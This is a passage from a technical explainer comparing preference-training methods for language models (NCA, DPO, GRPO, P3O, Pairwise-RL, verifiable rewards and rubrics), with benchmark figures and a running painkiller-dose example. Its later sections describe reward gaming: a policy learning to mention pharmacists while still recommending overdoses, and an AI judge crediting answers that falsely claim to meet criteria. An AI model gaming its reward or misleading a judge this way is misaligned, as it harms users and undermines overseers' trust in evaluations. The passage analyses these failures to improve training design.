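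Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) gives each answer's probability an absolute target. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, train the policy as if it had to guess whether a single answer came from the ideal policy or from the reference model. Let r_c = β log(p_c/q_c) for the chosen answer and r_d = β log(p_d/q_d) for the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

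−log σ(r_c) − ½ log σ(−r_c) − ½ log σ(−r_d)

The first term raises the chosen answer's probability, and the second limits the increase. They balance at r_c = log 2, so with β = 1 the target is twice the original probability. For the two training results in the earlier table, NCA's loss falls from 1.39 before training to 1.16 in the first but rises to 1.91 in the second, where the chosen answer's probability collapses. DPO's loss improves equally in both.

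The difference mattered most on reasoning tasks. Chen, He and colleagues trained two Mistral models on preference pairs for such tasks and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks of reasoning, coding and mathematics. The larger model scored 56.3 before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. The smaller model scored 24.5 before preference training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. When only a few answers are correct, any probability that a correct answer loses will usually go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several other studies in which DPO worsened performance in mathematics or reasoning.

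The absolute target made little difference on general instructions. Chen, He and colleagues trained two policies on GPT-4's ratings of four answers per prompt, one with NCA and the other with a related method that adjusts only relative probabilities. On MT-Bench, NCA scored 7.52 and the relative method 7.63, compared with 7.34 for DPO trained on pairs. Most of the gain over DPO seems to have come from using all four rated answers.

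NCA, too, sets an absolute target for each answer's probability but bases it only on relative quality. It converts the ratings for each prompt into weights that add up to 1, and adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the weights. If four answers are all rated 2 out of 10, each gets a weight of ¼, as it would if all four were rated 9. The terms that raise and lower each answer's probability then balance at the start of training, so the policy doesn't change. KTO would lower the probability of all four if annotators had labeled them undesirable.

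### Rewards relative to a group

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, makes any reward relative, even an absolute one. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and something scores them. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

The group average replaces PPO's second network, which saves memory and computation. As Lambert explains, the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. The table shows the effect on five groups of rewards.

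| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.043 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.043 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

Subtracting the average reward removes the group's overall level, so a group of poor answers looks the same as a group of good ones. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences, so a gain of 0.1 counts as much as the step from complete failure to success. If all the rewards are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, and implementations treat the group as having no signal. *NetRL* (2026), on managing computer networks, sets every advantage to zero when the standard deviation is below 0.00001. *APR* (2026) describes DAPO, a variant that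 discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch.

Some methods keep more information about how much rewards differ. *C-GRPO* (2026) subtracts each group's average reward but divides by the spread of the whole batch, so a prompt whose answers get very different rewards has more influence than one whose answers get similar rewards. Subtracting the average still removes the absolute level of the rewards.

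### The case for relative training

Wu and colleagues argued that if a reward model has learned only from comparisons, its reward levels may be arbitrary, and discarding them removes a source of noise. In their method, pairwise proximal policy optimization (P3O), the policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the update depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding the same constant to both rewards therefore has no effect. They tested P3O in 2023 on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On an Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge, P3O's answers won 57.0% of comparisons against PPO's and 69.3% against those of the model before reinforcement learning.

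GRPO also has theoretical support. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, in the limit, GRPO performs as well as an algorithm that knows the policy's true average reward for each prompt. Subtracting the group average therefore does little harm if the goal is to find better answers to that prompt. *NetRL* gives a practical reason for normalising: the size of the rewards may vary between network environments for reasons unrelated to the quality of a decision.

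ByteDance's Pairwise-RL, described in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), uses comparisons in both the reward model and policy training. The reward model compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, and the reward is the estimated probability that the new answer is better. The method averages the estimates over both orders of presentation, so an answer identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5.

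On ByteDance's internal tests, the method raised the overall score of a 70-billion-parameter model from 50.9 with ordinary PPO to 52.3. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. Scores rose from 52.1 to 55.1 on GPQA's science questions and from 84.3 to 86.7 on IFEval's instruction-following tasks, but fell from 47.4 to 45.9 on LiveCodeBench's coding problems. The method changed both the reward model and the policy algorithm, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

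Pairwise-RL also depends on a fixed point, the reference answer, which determines what a reward of 0.5 means. Xu, Zuo and colleagues varied how they chose the reference answer while training a smaller model.

| Reference answer | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 samples | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better references generally helped, but results declined when the reference was the best of more than 30 samples, which the researchers attribute to errors by the reward model that picked it. Surprisingly, using the worst of five samples worked better than using a single random one. They argue that a random sample may be good on one prompt and bad on another, which changes the meaning of the reward, whereas the worst of five is more consistently bad. The differences are small and the paper gives no margins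 of error, but the explanation fits a separate analysis in which less consistent references were associated with lower scores. A consistent reference can still be unacceptable. If it recommends five times the safe dose, an answer recommending four times the safe dose earns a high reward.

### Checkable answers and written rubrics

For mathematics and some other tasks, a program can replace the reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, in which the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise. GRPO then normalises the rewards within each group of answers, but the absolute standard still has an effect. When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, every correct answer gets a positive advantage and every wrong one a negative advantage. If all the answers are wrong, none gets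 a positive advantage.

A reward model trained on comparisons behaves differently in that last case. If it scores four answers that all recommend an overdose −8, −9, −9 and −9, GRPO gives the first an advantage of 1.73 and makes the policy more likely to produce it. A checker that compares each dose with the correct one would score all four 0, so the policy would not change.

A pass-or-fail reward also preserves some information about how hard a prompt is for the policy, because a rare success has much more influence than a routine one. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is 2.65 when one answer in eight is correct and 0.38 when seven in eight are.

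*Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), on a system that converts documents into structured text, argues that because a program can verify every reward, the advantage reflects "genuine task quality rather than a learned proxy". This is true only to the extent that the check covers what matters. A check of the final answer gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. It also gives the same zero to a serious attempt with one slip and to a string of random characters. *C-GRPO* addresses the second problem by giving −1, instead of the usual 0 for a wrong answer, to any answer with fewer than five tokens or fewer than eight different characters. This is meant to keep the policy from collapsing into degenerate output, but nine different letters repeated at random would still pass.

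Few programs can check advice to a parent, so a developer might write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or an AI judge applies to each answer. For the painkiller question, the rubric could give 0.1 for asking the child's weight, 0.1 for mentioning a pharmacist and 0.8 for a safe dose. Suppose four answers all ask about weight and recommend an overdose, and the fourth also mentions a pharmacist. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and GRPO reinforces the fourth answer as strongly as if it alone had been safe. The policy could learn to mention pharmacists while still recommending overdoses.

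The developer can close this gap by giving 0 to any answer with an unsafe dose, whatever else it contains. All four answers then score 0, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. But this works only if the judge recognises the unsafe dose, and only for dangers the rubric's author thought of. A rubric that checks the dose but not the child's other medicines would give full marks to an answer that ignores a dangerous interaction. An AI judge may also credit an answer for confidently claiming to meet a criterion it doesn't meet.

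Subtracting a fixed pass mark instead of the group average would preserve the absolute level of the scores. With a pass mark of 0.5, all four overdoses would get negative advantages and become less probable. As with DPO, however, making the sampled answers less probable doesn't determine which others become more probable, so the policy could move to a different overdose or to gibberish.

The policy can learn a better response if one of the sampled answers declines to give a dose. Under the earlier scoring of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, a response that sends the parent to a pharmacist gets an advantage of 2.65 when the other seven answers in its group are overdoses. But if the policy declines only once in 100 attempts, a group of eight has about an 8% chance of including such a response. In the other 92% of groups, if every answer is an overdose, all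 the rewards are −1 and GRPO leaves the policy unchanged.
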